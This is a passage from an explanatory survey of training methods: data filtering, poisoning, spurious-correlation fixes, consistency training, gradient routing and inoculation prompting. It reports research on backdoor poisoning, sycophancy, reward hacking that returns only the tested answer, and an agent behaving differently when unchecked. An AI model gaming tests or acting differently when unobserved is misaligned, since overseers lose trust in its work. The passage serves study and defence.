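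Adding more clean data may not dilute the effect of harmful documents either. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For this kind of attack, the number of documents a filter misses matters more than their share of the dataset. In the earlier example, a filter with 95 percent recall missed 5,000 documents, and it would miss 50,000 in a dataset ten times as large. But attackers design their documents to have a strong effect, so teaching a model a hazardous subject would probably take many more ordinary pages.

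A model can also produce unwanted content when its training set contains no examples of it. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators trained on data with no unsafe pictures still produced unsafe images 16.6 percent of the time in one set of tests. Further training on only safe pictures raised the rate to 25.3 percent. Using a safer version of the component that interprets prompts, without the further training, lowered the rate from 16.6 to 9.6 percent. This suggests that some of the unsafe content came from that component, which had its own training data.

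### Dual-use knowledge and censorship

Some hazardous knowledge is too useful to remove. Programmers need to understand how hackers break into systems in order to defend them, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the effect of filtering on such closely linked abilities as an open question. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could offer a filtered model to the public and a complete one to trusted users. It could make the complete model by adding the missing material to the filtered one instead of training from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues propose giving trusted users access to a separate database, since a filtered model can use information in its prompt. Both proposals require the company to control who uses the model, which it cannot do once it has released the parameters.

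A government could use the same methods to keep a political subject out of a model. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that safety researchers are improving techniques that also serve censorship and manipulation. They cite a 2024 Financial Times report that Chinese AI companies remove "problematic" information from their training data and collect keywords that conflict with "core socialist values". Some models from Western companies also avoid sensitive subjects when users write in simplified Chinese, because much of the available text in that form has already been through state censorship.

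Ball and Hackemann consider pretraining filters the hardest to misuse of the methods they compare, because only an organisation with enormous computing resources can retrain a large model. But filters also change a model most deeply. A user may notice when a model refuses to discuss a massacre, but might mistake a deliberate gap in its knowledge for ordinary ignorance. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models can still use information given in a prompt. This weakness of filtering helps here, because a user who has a document about the missing event can give it to the model.

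Ball and Hackemann call for better auditing, competition between models and public education, not for an end to alignment research. Their argument is also a reason for developers to disclose what they remove, because outsiders cannot otherwise tell a filter that removes information about weapons from one that removes political opinions.

### What developers report doing

Developers disclose few details about their filters. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mentioned removing harmful content from pretraining data, but none said precisely what it had removed, how much, or how it had checked the results. In the model card for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models released in August 2025, OpenAI says that it filtered out harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. It reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear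 material. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that model cards still often omit the amount of data filtered and the computation used to filter it.

Reflection AI describes more general filtering for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The company removed duplicate text, sensitive personal data, and sexual or other "not safe for work" content. It plans to add filters for specific harms, but for now it relies mainly on post-training to make Beam refuse dangerous requests. In the company's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests and complied with 81.5 percent of harmless ones. However, anyone can fine-tune the released model, and refusal training is usually easy to undo. Reflection AI rates the added risk as limited because similar open models are already available.

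Developers of biological models have used more specific filters. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins, which made it much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in such proteins but cost it little accuracy on others. Other researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities. They could not tell how much of the lost ability they had restored because they had no unfiltered version of Evo 2 for comparison.

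## Can the training objective be changed so that a model ignores a spurious correlation?

A filter can discard a document about a toxin, but it can't remove the background from a dataset of car photographs, because every photograph has one. A developer can instead change the training objective so that it rewards a network less for using the misleading feature. The methods differ mainly in how much the developer must already know. Some need a person to label the group each example belongs to, such as country cars in a city, and others try to infer which feature is unwanted.

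### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst. Sagawa and colleagues look for the parameters θ that minimise

max [L₁(θ), L₂(θ), …, L_m(θ)]

where L₁ is the average loss on the first group and m is the number of groups. Suppose one network has a loss of 0.05 on the 96 percent of car photographs with a matching background, and losses of 1.2 and 1.6 on the two rare groups. Its average loss is 0.104. Another network has a loss of 0.2 on every group. The first network is better on average, but the second has a much lower maximum, so group DRO would choose it.

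In practice, the training software gives each group a weight and adjusts the weights gradually. At each update, it multiplies each group's weight by e^(ηL), where L is the group's current loss and η sets how fast the weights change, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The table shows one update for the first network, with η = 1 and all four weights starting at 25 percent.

| Group | Loss | Weight in ordinary training | Group DRO weight after one update |
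|---|---|---|---|
| City car in a city | 0.05 | 48% | 10% |
| Country car in the country | 0.05 | 48% | 10% |
| City car in the country | 1.2 | 2% | 32% |
| Country car in a city | 1.6 | 2% | 48% |

The software then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the weighted loss. The two rare groups now have 80 percent of the weight, compared with 4 percent in ordinary training. If another group later has the highest loss, its weight will grow fastest.

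A low maximum loss across the groups protects against any change in their proportions, because the average loss over a mixture of groups cannot exceed the loss on the worst one. It does not protect against situations that none of the groups covers.

Group DRO also does little for a network that can memorise its training data, because the training loss is close to zero in every group. Sagawa and colleagues found that it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0 to 76.9 percent in such networks but left CelebA at 41.1 percent. It worked much better when they prevented memorisation with a strong penalty on large parameters or by stopping training early. With early stopping, worst-group accuracy reached 86.0 percent on Waterbirds, 88.3 percent on CelebA and 77.7 percent on MultiNLI, while average accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower than with ordinary training.

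Early stopping alone did not solve the problem, since ordinary training with the same early stopping scored only 6.7 percent on the worst Waterbirds group. When a network cannot fit every photograph, the errors under ordinary training fall on the rare ones.

Even then, small groups need extra attention because a network's accuracy on them drops more between training and testing. In one Waterbirds network, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 point for the largest. The researchers therefore tried adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant the developer chooses. The amount added for a group of 56 images is about eight times the amount added for a group of 3,600.

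### Reweighting and last-layer retraining

Reweighting is simpler than group DRO. The developer sets each group's weight before training, usually in inverse proportion to the group's size, and does not change it. Like group DRO, reweighting does little for a network large enough to memorise the rare examples.

The last layer of an image network combines the features from the earlier layers into an answer. In 2022, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues proposed last-layer retraining, which keeps a trained network's features and refits only the last layer on a small set of examples with equal numbers from each group. In the earlier example with two features, the network had learned to recognise the car but still relied on the background. In the balanced set, the background matches the right class half the time, so its log-odds are zero, while those of the car are still 2.20. The new last layer will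 therefore rely on the car.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) compares these methods. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, MetaShift (natural photographs), and UrbanCars-B (a version of UrbanCars).

| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with balanced classes | 81.2% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
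| Training with balanced groups | 90.0% | 75.7% | 74.5% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 74.1% | 71.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.1% | 75.2% | 77.5% |

All three methods that use group labels do well on Waterbirds, where balancing the classes alone helps a lot. On MetaShift, the differences are within the variation between training runs. Small differences on Waterbirds also mean little, because the scores for group DRO and last-layer retraining come from earlier publications.

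Last-layer retraining takes little compute and needs group labels for only a small part of the data, but it can only use features that the network has already learned. In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, networks ignored 49 perfectly predictive features in favour of an easy one, so a new last layer might have had no better feature to use.

Getting group labels is the main practical obstacle for all these methods. Someone has to suspect the background before anyone can label it, and checking thousands of medical images for an unknown shortcut is expensive. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested correction methods under conditions that a developer of medical software might face, with very little data and very strong spurious correlations. They tried to generate the labels automatically with a tool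 that groups images by the regions that most influenced the network's answer. The tool worked poorly when features were complex or the rare groups were tiny.

Choosing the settings was also unreliable. If the rarest group makes up 1 percent of a 500-image validation set (the data a developer uses to compare versions of a model), it has only five images. One more correct answer raises the group's accuracy by 20 percentage points, so chance can determine which version looks best. Delzer and Bender point out that the original tests of group DRO and similar methods often used validation sets with plenty of rare examples, which made the methods look more practical than they are.

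The most consistent method in their comparison alters training images so that the network's answer changes, then adds the altered images to the training data to break the correlation. It was also the only method that did not need group labels. But Bender helped develop it, and the study applied group DRO to networks that were already biased rather than from the start of training.

### Looking for what stays the same

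Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs to know where each example came from, but not which feature is spurious. The developer divides the training data into environments, such as hospitals or cities. The network has a part φ that extracts features and a classifier w that turns them into an answer. IRM looks for the φ and w that minimise

R₁(w, φ) + R₂(w, φ) + …

on the condition that w is the best possible classifier for those features in every environment separately. R₁ is the average loss in the first environment.

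Suppose the background matches the car in 99 percent of photographs from one city and 85 percent from another, while the car feature is right 90 percent of the time in both. If the cities supply equal numbers of photographs, the background is right 92 percent of the time overall, so ordinary training would rely on it. But the best weight for the background is 4.60 in the first city (ln 99) and 1.73 in the second (ln 5.67), while the best weight for the car is 2.20 in both. An objective that requires the same weight to be best in both cities would therefore exclude the background. A network that uses only the car is 2 points less accurate in training but keeps its 90 percent accuracy if the background becomes useless.

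Checking the condition exactly would mean recomputing the best classifier for each environment after every change to the features. Developers instead add to the loss a penalty that grows if a small change to the classifier would improve its results in any one environment.

IRM fails if the environments don't expose the spurious correlation. If the background were right 92 percent of the time in both cities, IRM wouldn't penalize a model for using it. The survey by Ye and colleagues cites a 2022 analysis that calls this requirement "falsity exposure" and adds a second, "label balance", which means that each label must be equally common in every environment. Suppose city cars make up half of the photographs in one city, and a photograph that looks like a city car shows one 90 percent of the time. If city cars make up 80 percent of the photographs in another city, that figure is 97 percent there.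 The relation between the intended feature and the label then also differs between environments, so IRM may discard or distort a useful feature.

A network that memorises its training data can satisfy the condition too, since its loss is close to zero in every training environment and no classifier could do much better. A variant of the method infers the environments from the data, but in earlier tests it scored 77.2 percent on the worst Waterbirds group, below the 81.2 percent that Fazla and Hashemi obtained by balancing the classes.

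### The DomainBed objection

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that specialised methods looked good because researchers had compared them with poorly tuned ordinary training, or had chosen their settings after seeing the test results. A method such as IRM has an additional setting, the strength of its penalty, which someone has to choose without data from the place where the model will be used. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a method incomplete unless it includes a rule for this choice.

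The researchers built a shared test called DomainBed, with seven image datasets, nine training methods and three ways of choosing settings. One dataset, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. A network is trained on three of these styles and then tested on the fourth. The researchers tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method on every test and repeated the entire study three times, which required training 45,900 networks.

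Carefully tuned ordinary training had a higher average score than the best published result on each of four standard datasets. It scored 85.7 percent on PACS, compared with 84.5 percent for the best specialised method, and 67.5 percent on Office-Home, compared with 65.5 percent. When all nine methods used the same networks and tuning, none clearly beat ordinary training.

The result also supports scale to some extent. Most earlier studies of PACS used an 18-layer network, while Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a 50-layer one. They also varied the training images by cropping, flipping and recolouring them. A developer with limited time might therefore gain more from a larger network and more varied images than from a new objective.

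One reply is that the way DomainBed chooses settings could make IRM look useless even when it works. Its standard rule picks the version that is most accurate on held-out data from the training environments, and *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) points out that this data contains the same spurious correlation. In the example with two cities, the network that uses only the car scores 90 percent on such data and the one that follows the background scores 92 percent, so the rule would reject the network that had solved the problem.

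*Moment Alignment* (2025) argues that choosing settings with some data from the target environment is more realistic, because few organisations would deploy a model without trying it there first. DomainBed includes this option, but its creators do not consider it a fair benchmark because it gives the developer access to the test conditions. Both positions are reasonable. A hospital could label a few hundred of its own X-rays before installing a system, but it could also use them to retrain the last layer, so a specialised objective would have to outperform that retraining. When nobody can sample the target conditions in advance, the only realistic rule is to choose settings without target data.

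In six of DomainBed's seven datasets, the environments differ mainly in the appearance of the images, such as drawing style, and probably not in the relation between image and label. The exception is a set of coloured digits. DomainBed is therefore strong evidence that these objectives don't help a network recognise a dog in a new artistic style. It is weaker evidence about whether they help a network ignore a known shortcut, such as the background in Waterbirds, where group DRO produced large gains.

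More recent comparisons have not overturned the finding. The table gives average accuracy on unfamiliar environments from two of them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports results for VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, and *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports results for PACS. The CORAL method makes the averages and correlations of a network's features similar across environments.

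| Method | VLCS | PACS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.5% | 83.8% |
| IRM | 78.5% | 81.1% |
| CORAL | 78.8% | 83.5% |

IRM is slightly better than ordinary training on one dataset and worse on the other. A newer method, SAGM, reached 86.4 percent accuracy on PACS, but ordinary training scored 85.7 percent there in 2020. Differences in implementation can therefore be almost as large as the gain from a better objective.

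The latest comparison, *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), suggests that the benefit depends on how much of the network is trained. Its proposed method gained between 2 and 4 points on three datasets when the researchers trained only the final part of a pretrained network. When they fine-tuned the whole network, the method scored 95.0 percent, compared with 95.1 percent for ordinary training and 95.2 percent for IRM. However, they ran this second test only with photographs as the unfamiliar style. Ordinary training had already reached 93.2 percent on photographs without fine-tuning, compared with 37.6 percent on sketches, so there was little room for improvement.

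### Guessing which feature is unwanted

Some methods try to work without group labels or environments. Because of simplicity bias, they assume that a feature the network learns easily is likely to be spurious.

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a network's last layer. Developers usually penalise large weights in this layer, which favours features that vary widely. Suppose the background feature varies five times as widely as the car feature. A weight of 0.2 on the background then has the same effect on the answer as a weight of 1 on the car. The penalty is proportional to the square of the weight, which is 0.04 for the background and 1 for the car, so the penalty for using the car is 25 times as large.

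Whitening removes this advantage. It rescales the features and removes the correlations between them, so that the data varies equally in every direction. The developer then fits a new last layer to the whitened features. This takes little computation, and the developer doesn't need to know what the spurious correlation is.

On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points. When the features were rescaled without removing their correlations, that accuracy was 23.6 points lower than with whitening. Whitening also helped significantly on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI, where words such as "never" are the misleading clue. Holstege and colleagues suggest that these words may not be a simple feature as they define it, and that a model may need them to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

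Whitening removes a useful advantage when the intended feature is the one that varies most. It can also magnify directions that contain only noise. The researchers limit this by adjusting their estimates of how much each direction varies. Whitening does not help when the spurious feature is the better predictor, as the background was in the earlier example.

Fazla and Hashemi use the speed of learning to choose better training examples. Their method has four steps:

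1. Train a first network to rely on the easy feature. After each pass through the data, give each example a weight of e^(−loss/median loss), so that an example with a tenth of the median loss counts 0.90 and one with three times the median counts 0.05.
2. Train a second network on what the first one failed to explain. The loss takes the first network's prediction into account, so the second gains little by learning the same feature.
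3. Average each example's loss over the course of training, separately for the two networks. This average is a cheap estimate of how much a network has to memorise the example.
4. Keep the examples that were hard for the first network, which are probably those with a misleading background. Fill the remaining places with other examples, using the second network's losses, and train an ordinary network on the selection.

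With only 10 percent of the data, this ordinary network reached 91.9 percent worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, about the same as group DRO and last-layer retraining. It scored 79.4 percent on MetaShift and 84.3 percent on UrbanCars-B, higher than all the methods in the earlier table. But average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.0 to 92.8 percent. A random selection with equal numbers from each group did slightly better on the worst Waterbirds group, at 92.7 percent, but it required labels.

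The method depends on the network learning the spurious feature first. The researchers' mathematical analysis expresses this condition as

s × (2α − 1) > c

where s and c are the strengths of the spurious and intended features, and α is the share of examples in which the spurious feature matches the label. If α is 95 percent, the spurious feature must be at least 1.1 times as strong as the intended one. If α is 60 percent, it must be five times as strong. The method is therefore best suited to severe biases.

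If the guess is wrong, the first network learns the intended feature, and the method would fill the training set with the examples that network finds hard, which are unusual cars or mislabelled photographs. In the experiment by Gema and colleagues, for instance, hours of study were the best predictor of students' grades and probably easy to learn. A method that treated study hours as a shortcut could push a model towards sleep and stress, which predict grades less well.

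A developer can discover such a mistake only by testing the model on the groups that matter, which again requires group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that all the methods in its comparison used group labels to choose the final model, including those that trained without them. Fazla and Hashemi report that their method uses no group labels, either to train the model or to choose the final one.

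### Teaching a language model that two answers are equally good

Language models can learn shortcuts from preference data too. If people usually prefer the longer of two answers, the model may learn to write long answers even when the extra length adds nothing. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) traces this to two causes. Preferred answers may have more of an irrelevant feature, such as length, on average, or the feature may be correlated with real quality, so that training rewards the feature as well as the quality. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove either cause.

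Their remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in the irrelevant feature. Each answer counts as the winner half the time. If m measures how strongly the model favours one answer over the other, the average loss on a tie is

−½ × [ln σ(m) + ln σ(−m)]

where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) converts the difference into a probability. The loss is 0.69 when m is 0 and 1.13 when m is 2, so training pushes m back towards zero. Because the answers are equally good, the model can do this only by giving less weight to the feature that distinguishes them.

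The model learns nothing from a tie if it already treats the two answers alike. Moya and colleagues therefore first train a model on ordinary preferences, measure m for every available tie and keep the ties for which m is furthest from zero. They then train a new model on the preferences and the selected ties together.

They tested the method on a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. In one task, the model chose between two invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and a fixed random element determined the better hotel, while seven irrelevant details, such as the age of the building, usually indicated the better hotel in training and the worse one in the test. The model was right 92.1 percent of the time with 500 selected ties and 74.6 percent with 500 random ties. In the other task, safe answers usually contained more emojis than unsafe ones in training and fewer in the test.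 Accuracy was 68.4 percent with selected ties and 59.3 percent with random ties. The advantage of selecting ties shrinks as the number of ties grows, and disappears when the developer can use them all.

In both tasks, the researchers added the irrelevant features themselves, so they could make a perfect tie by deleting the emojis or swapping the seven details. Ties are harder to make from real preference data. For example, a shorter version of a medical answer may leave out a warning, and calling the two answers a tie would then teach the model to ignore a real difference in quality. Moya and colleagues leave open how to make reliable ties from natural data and how many to use.

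*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) always marks the answer with the less favoured style as the winner, rather than splitting the wins equally, and weights these pairs just enough to cancel the average preference for the other style. This removes the first of the two causes at the start of training, but training can still reinforce the style because it correlates with accurate content.

### Consistency can preserve a fault

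A more general approach, consistency training, teaches a model to give similar answers to related prompts. If an irrelevant remark by the user changes the model's answer, this training should teach it to ignore the remark. The model's own outputs serve as the training examples, so people don't have to write them.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods at the UK AI Security Institute. They first deliberately trained 108 versions of open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to have a fault. Some exploited flaws in how their work was graded, and others showed emergent misalignment. A third group had learned a spurious correlation between mentions of ambiance and particular ratings in restaurant reviews. The last group was sycophantic. In training, these models had seen only users whose solutions to a mathematics problem were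 correct, and they had learned to confirm incorrect solutions too.

Consistency training reduced the exploitation of grading flaws in 63 percent of runs and emergent misalignment in 72 percent. It reduced sycophancy in only 25 percent and usually made it worse. It weakened the spurious correlation in half of the runs and strengthened it in the other half, which is no better than chance.

One method trains the model so that its internal activity on a prompt with a misleading cue matches its activity on the same prompt without the cue. It lowered the rate of grading exploits by an average of 55 percentage points but raised sycophancy by 19. The sycophantic models often gave flattering answers even without the cue, so the training copied this fault to the prompts with the cue. Earlier studies had found that the method reduced sycophancy, but they used models whose answers without the cue were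 mostly sound.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes faults that vary from one prompt to the next and strengthens those that are stable. The grading exploits took many forms, while the sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise. The effect also depended on earlier post-training. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models that had only been pretrained before the researchers added the fault, but hardly changed it in the versions Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The researchers recommend correcting stable faults before consistency training and testing the model again afterwards, particularly if its size has changed. In a few exploratory runs on models with 70 billion parameters, consistency training increased the exploitation of grading flaws, which it had usually reduced in smaller models.

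## Can a model train on unwanted material without the lesson carrying into normal use?

Data filtering works only if the filter finds the unwanted documents, and it also discards anything useful in them. Two newer methods keep the documents in the training data. Gradient routing confines what the model learns from them to a small set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction requesting the bad behaviour to each bad example, so that the model associates the behaviour with the instruction. The developer leaves the instruction out in normal use.

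### How gradient routing works

In ordinary training, any example can change any parameter. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed setting parts of the gradient to zero, so that a labelled example changes only the parameters the developer has chosen. The rest of the network still helps process the example but learns nothing from it.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version at Anthropic, called selective gradient masking. It has six steps:

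1. Reserve a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. In their largest model, this was 1 of 32 attention heads (the components that relate words to each other) and 64 of 4,096 other units.
2. Sort the training text into unwanted text, text that is almost certainly harmless, and unlabelled text.
3. On the unwanted text, update only the reserved parameters.
4. On the harmless text, switch the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.
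5. On the unlabelled text, train the whole network as usual.
6. After training, set the reserved parameters to zero.

In the fifth step, an unlabelled page about viruses can change any parameter, but it changes those outside the reserved part only slightly. By then the labelled pages have trained the reserved part to predict text about viruses, so it already predicts much of the new page correctly and leaves little error to correct. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption.

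The researchers saw a sign of this in a model with 303 million parameters. They confined what the model learned from the word "California" to a single number in its internal activity. After training, the words most closely tied to that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not confined what the model learned from those words.

Shilov and colleagues tested the explanation by measuring gradients in a model trained to keep Spanish in its reserved part. Even without masking, new Spanish text mainly changed the reserved parameters. But the other parameters received updates of similar size from Spanish and English, so gradient size can't fully explain why so little Spanish ended up in them.

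### What happens when labels are missing?

In an early test, Cloud and colleagues tried to remove what a small model had learned from stories about forests. Gradient routing removed more than data filtering whenever some of the stories were unlabeled. But the more text they routed, the worse the model became at other stories.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much the rest of the network learns from unlabelled material. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, and left 20 percent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was about 0.7 percent of the unlabelled text. With a filter it would have been 100 percent, because any Spanish text the filter missed would have been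 ordinary training data.

They also tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, using topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier. A weak filter removed only the biology articles. A strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, since those contain some biology. The table shows what share of an ordinary model's training computation would be enough to predict each kind of text as well as these models do.

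| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | Gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 93% | 33% | 62% |
| Other subjects | 110% | 115% | 95% |

Masking removed the most biology and kept much more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. Its advantage over the weak filter is less clear, because that filter removed nearly as much biology and did little damage elsewhere. Masking also set the model back on other subjects by the equivalent of about 5 percent of the training computation, whereas the filtered models improved on them because they used the saved computation to train on the remaining articles. In the Spanish experiments, filtering could remove the language as thoroughly as masking only when the labels missed nothing. Masking is therefore most useful when a developer knows that the labels are incomplete and a few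 missed documents could do harm.

Masking resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. The masked model needed 350 steps of further training, with 92 million tokens of biology, to predict biology text as well as the ordinary model. The strictly filtered model also needed 350 steps, and the weakly filtered one needed 325. When the researchers instead removed biology after training, with a standard unlearning method, the model needed only 50. When the models started with equal general ability, the masked one at first relearned biology faster than the weakly filtered one, so some of its knowledge was probably easier to recover. Shilov and colleagues expect a masked model, like a filtered one, to use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt.

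### Larger models and separate modules

In these experiments, leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. That is encouraging, but leakage is measured as a share of the unlabelled text. Larger models train on more text, so the total amount that leaks could still grow.

In the original study, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a small part of their largest model, which had 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting that part raised the loss by 1.94 on ordinary web text and by 1.69 on virology text. Brief fine-tuning repaired most of the general damage. After further training on two virology documents, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on virology text, but only 0.03 higher on ordinary text.

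In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to 5 billion parameters. They added a small module to each layer for every sensitive subject. The subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Text on a subject always updated that subject's module, and in the main experiment it also updated the shared network about half the time. Switching off a module removed most of what the model had learned about that subject.

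A company could then give virologists a model with the virology module switched on and everyone else a model without it. Four modules allow 16 combinations from one training run, while filtering would need a separate run for each. Selective gradient masking is less suited to serving both groups. Before Shilov and colleagues deleted the reserved part, their standard model predicted biology only as well as an ordinary model trained with 15 percent of the computation, so it would have been a poor tool for biologists. A looser version matched an ordinary model trained with 70 percent of the computation before the deletion and 12 percent after.

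Roland and colleagues also labelled only half of their training data in one experiment with models of 800 million parameters. The modular model did as well on the subjects it was meant to lose as an ordinary model trained with 60 percent of the computation. For data filtering, the figure was 85 percent. Both figures are high partly because much of what a model needs to predict a virology paper is general knowledge of language, which neither method is meant to remove.

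With complete labels, the modular models performed similarly to filtered ones at every size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The gap between them and ordinary models on the removed subjects widened with size, although the researchers trained only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion parameters. Low-rank adapters, small add-ons fitted to a finished model, did about as well as the modules when labels were complete, but worse when labels were missing or when the researchers switched on several adapters at once.

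Nobody yet knows whether this separation survives post-training, which might strengthen or weaken it. Roland and colleagues have not tried the method in a commercial model, and they expect some developers would rather avoid the extra complexity. Nearly all the evidence on language models comes from measuring prediction loss, not from testing what someone could do with the remaining knowledge.

Gradient routing can separate behaviours as well as subjects. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent on a grid of 25 squares to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. In some rounds, the training software could not check which one the agent had reached. With ordinary rewards, the agent learned to avoid the ghost when the software could check and to head for a nearby ghost when it could not. The researchers instead used the checked rounds to train a separate module for each target, then kept only the diamond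 module. With checks on 5 percent of the squares, this worked about as well as the other methods did with 30 percent. However, the task was far simpler than the work of an assistant that writes code.

### Asking for the behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting is easier to apply, because it changes only the text of the training examples. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) published it in the same month, both under the title *Inoculation Prompting*. Suppose a dataset of programming exercises contains solutions that cheat by returning the answer to the one test they have to pass. The table shows an invented example.

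| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Write a function that finds the largest number in a list. For the list 3, 8, 5 it must return 8. | The same |
| Added instruction | None | Write code that passes this test but fails on other lists. |
| Sample answer | A function that always returns 8 | The same |
| Prompt in use | The task alone | The task alone |

In ordinary fine-tuning, the model can fit a sample answer that cheats only by becoming more inclined to cheat. If the prompt tells it to cheat, it can fit the same answer by following that instruction, which it may already do. Suppose the model would cheat on 1 percent of such tasks by itself and on 90 percent when told to. If cheating were a single choice, the gradient towards it would be proportional to 0.99 without the instruction and 0.10 with it, or about a tenth as strong. The model can still learn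 from the answer how to write a valid function.

Tan and colleagues tested this explanation with an invented association. They taught a model that an assistant named Bob speaks Spanish, then fine-tuned it on answers in Spanish and capital letters, with the instruction "You are Bob." This kept Spanish out of the model's normal answers about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish during fine-tuning. A similar association between the name Alice and capital letters worked less well, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

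The method can separate two lessons that appear together in every example. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with an added instruction to speak Spanish. The model later answered in English, often in capitals. The instruction also made GPT-4.1 learn the capitals less well, though this did not happen with a smaller open model. The same approach might work for McGrath's mathematics in pirate speech, where a filter could not separate the two lessons.

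### Which instructions work?

Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2 model entirely on cheating solutions. With two of the four instructions they tried, it wrote correct programs more often than before fine-tuning. They also trained the model on restaurant reviews in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a high rating, and told it during training to rate such reviews higher. On test reviews with the opposite pattern, the best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to this spurious correlation.

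Small differences in an instruction's wording can matter a lot. In a test of sycophancy, telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked well, while "respond as if" worked much less well. Wichers and colleagues therefore suggest trying several instructions on the model before training and using the one that produces the most unwanted behaviour. In four comparisons, the correlation between how much unwanted behaviour an instruction produced beforehand and how well it later worked ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. This selection method didn't help with Qwen 2, which had not yet learned to follow instructions and didn't cheat when told to.

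A developer may also add the instruction to good examples by mistake. This did not significantly reduce performance on the tasks, though in one case the model became worse at following other instructions.

Tan and colleagues also used the method against emergent misalignment. During training, they told GPT-4.1 that it was "a malicious, evil assistant". This almost eliminated the broad misalignment that models otherwise learned from insecure code, reward hacking examples and even a harmless dataset about unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. To prevent that too, a developer would need a different instruction or better data.

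### When cheating in training leads to other misbehaviour

Those experiments used fixed sample answers. In reinforcement learning, a model can discover how to cheat, and a flawed test will then reward the cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied this at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in the prompt or through invented documents added to its training. One trick was to end the test program early with a code that signals success. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on programming tasks where the tricks worked.

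Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in tests unrelated to these tasks. The invented documents alone did not cause this, so the cheating appeared to be responsible. Telling models during training that cheating was allowed, a method called inoculation prompting, reduced the wider misbehaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has used this method in its production training. It also notes that in the Anthropic study, later training on human preferences left one model misaligned only in certain contexts.

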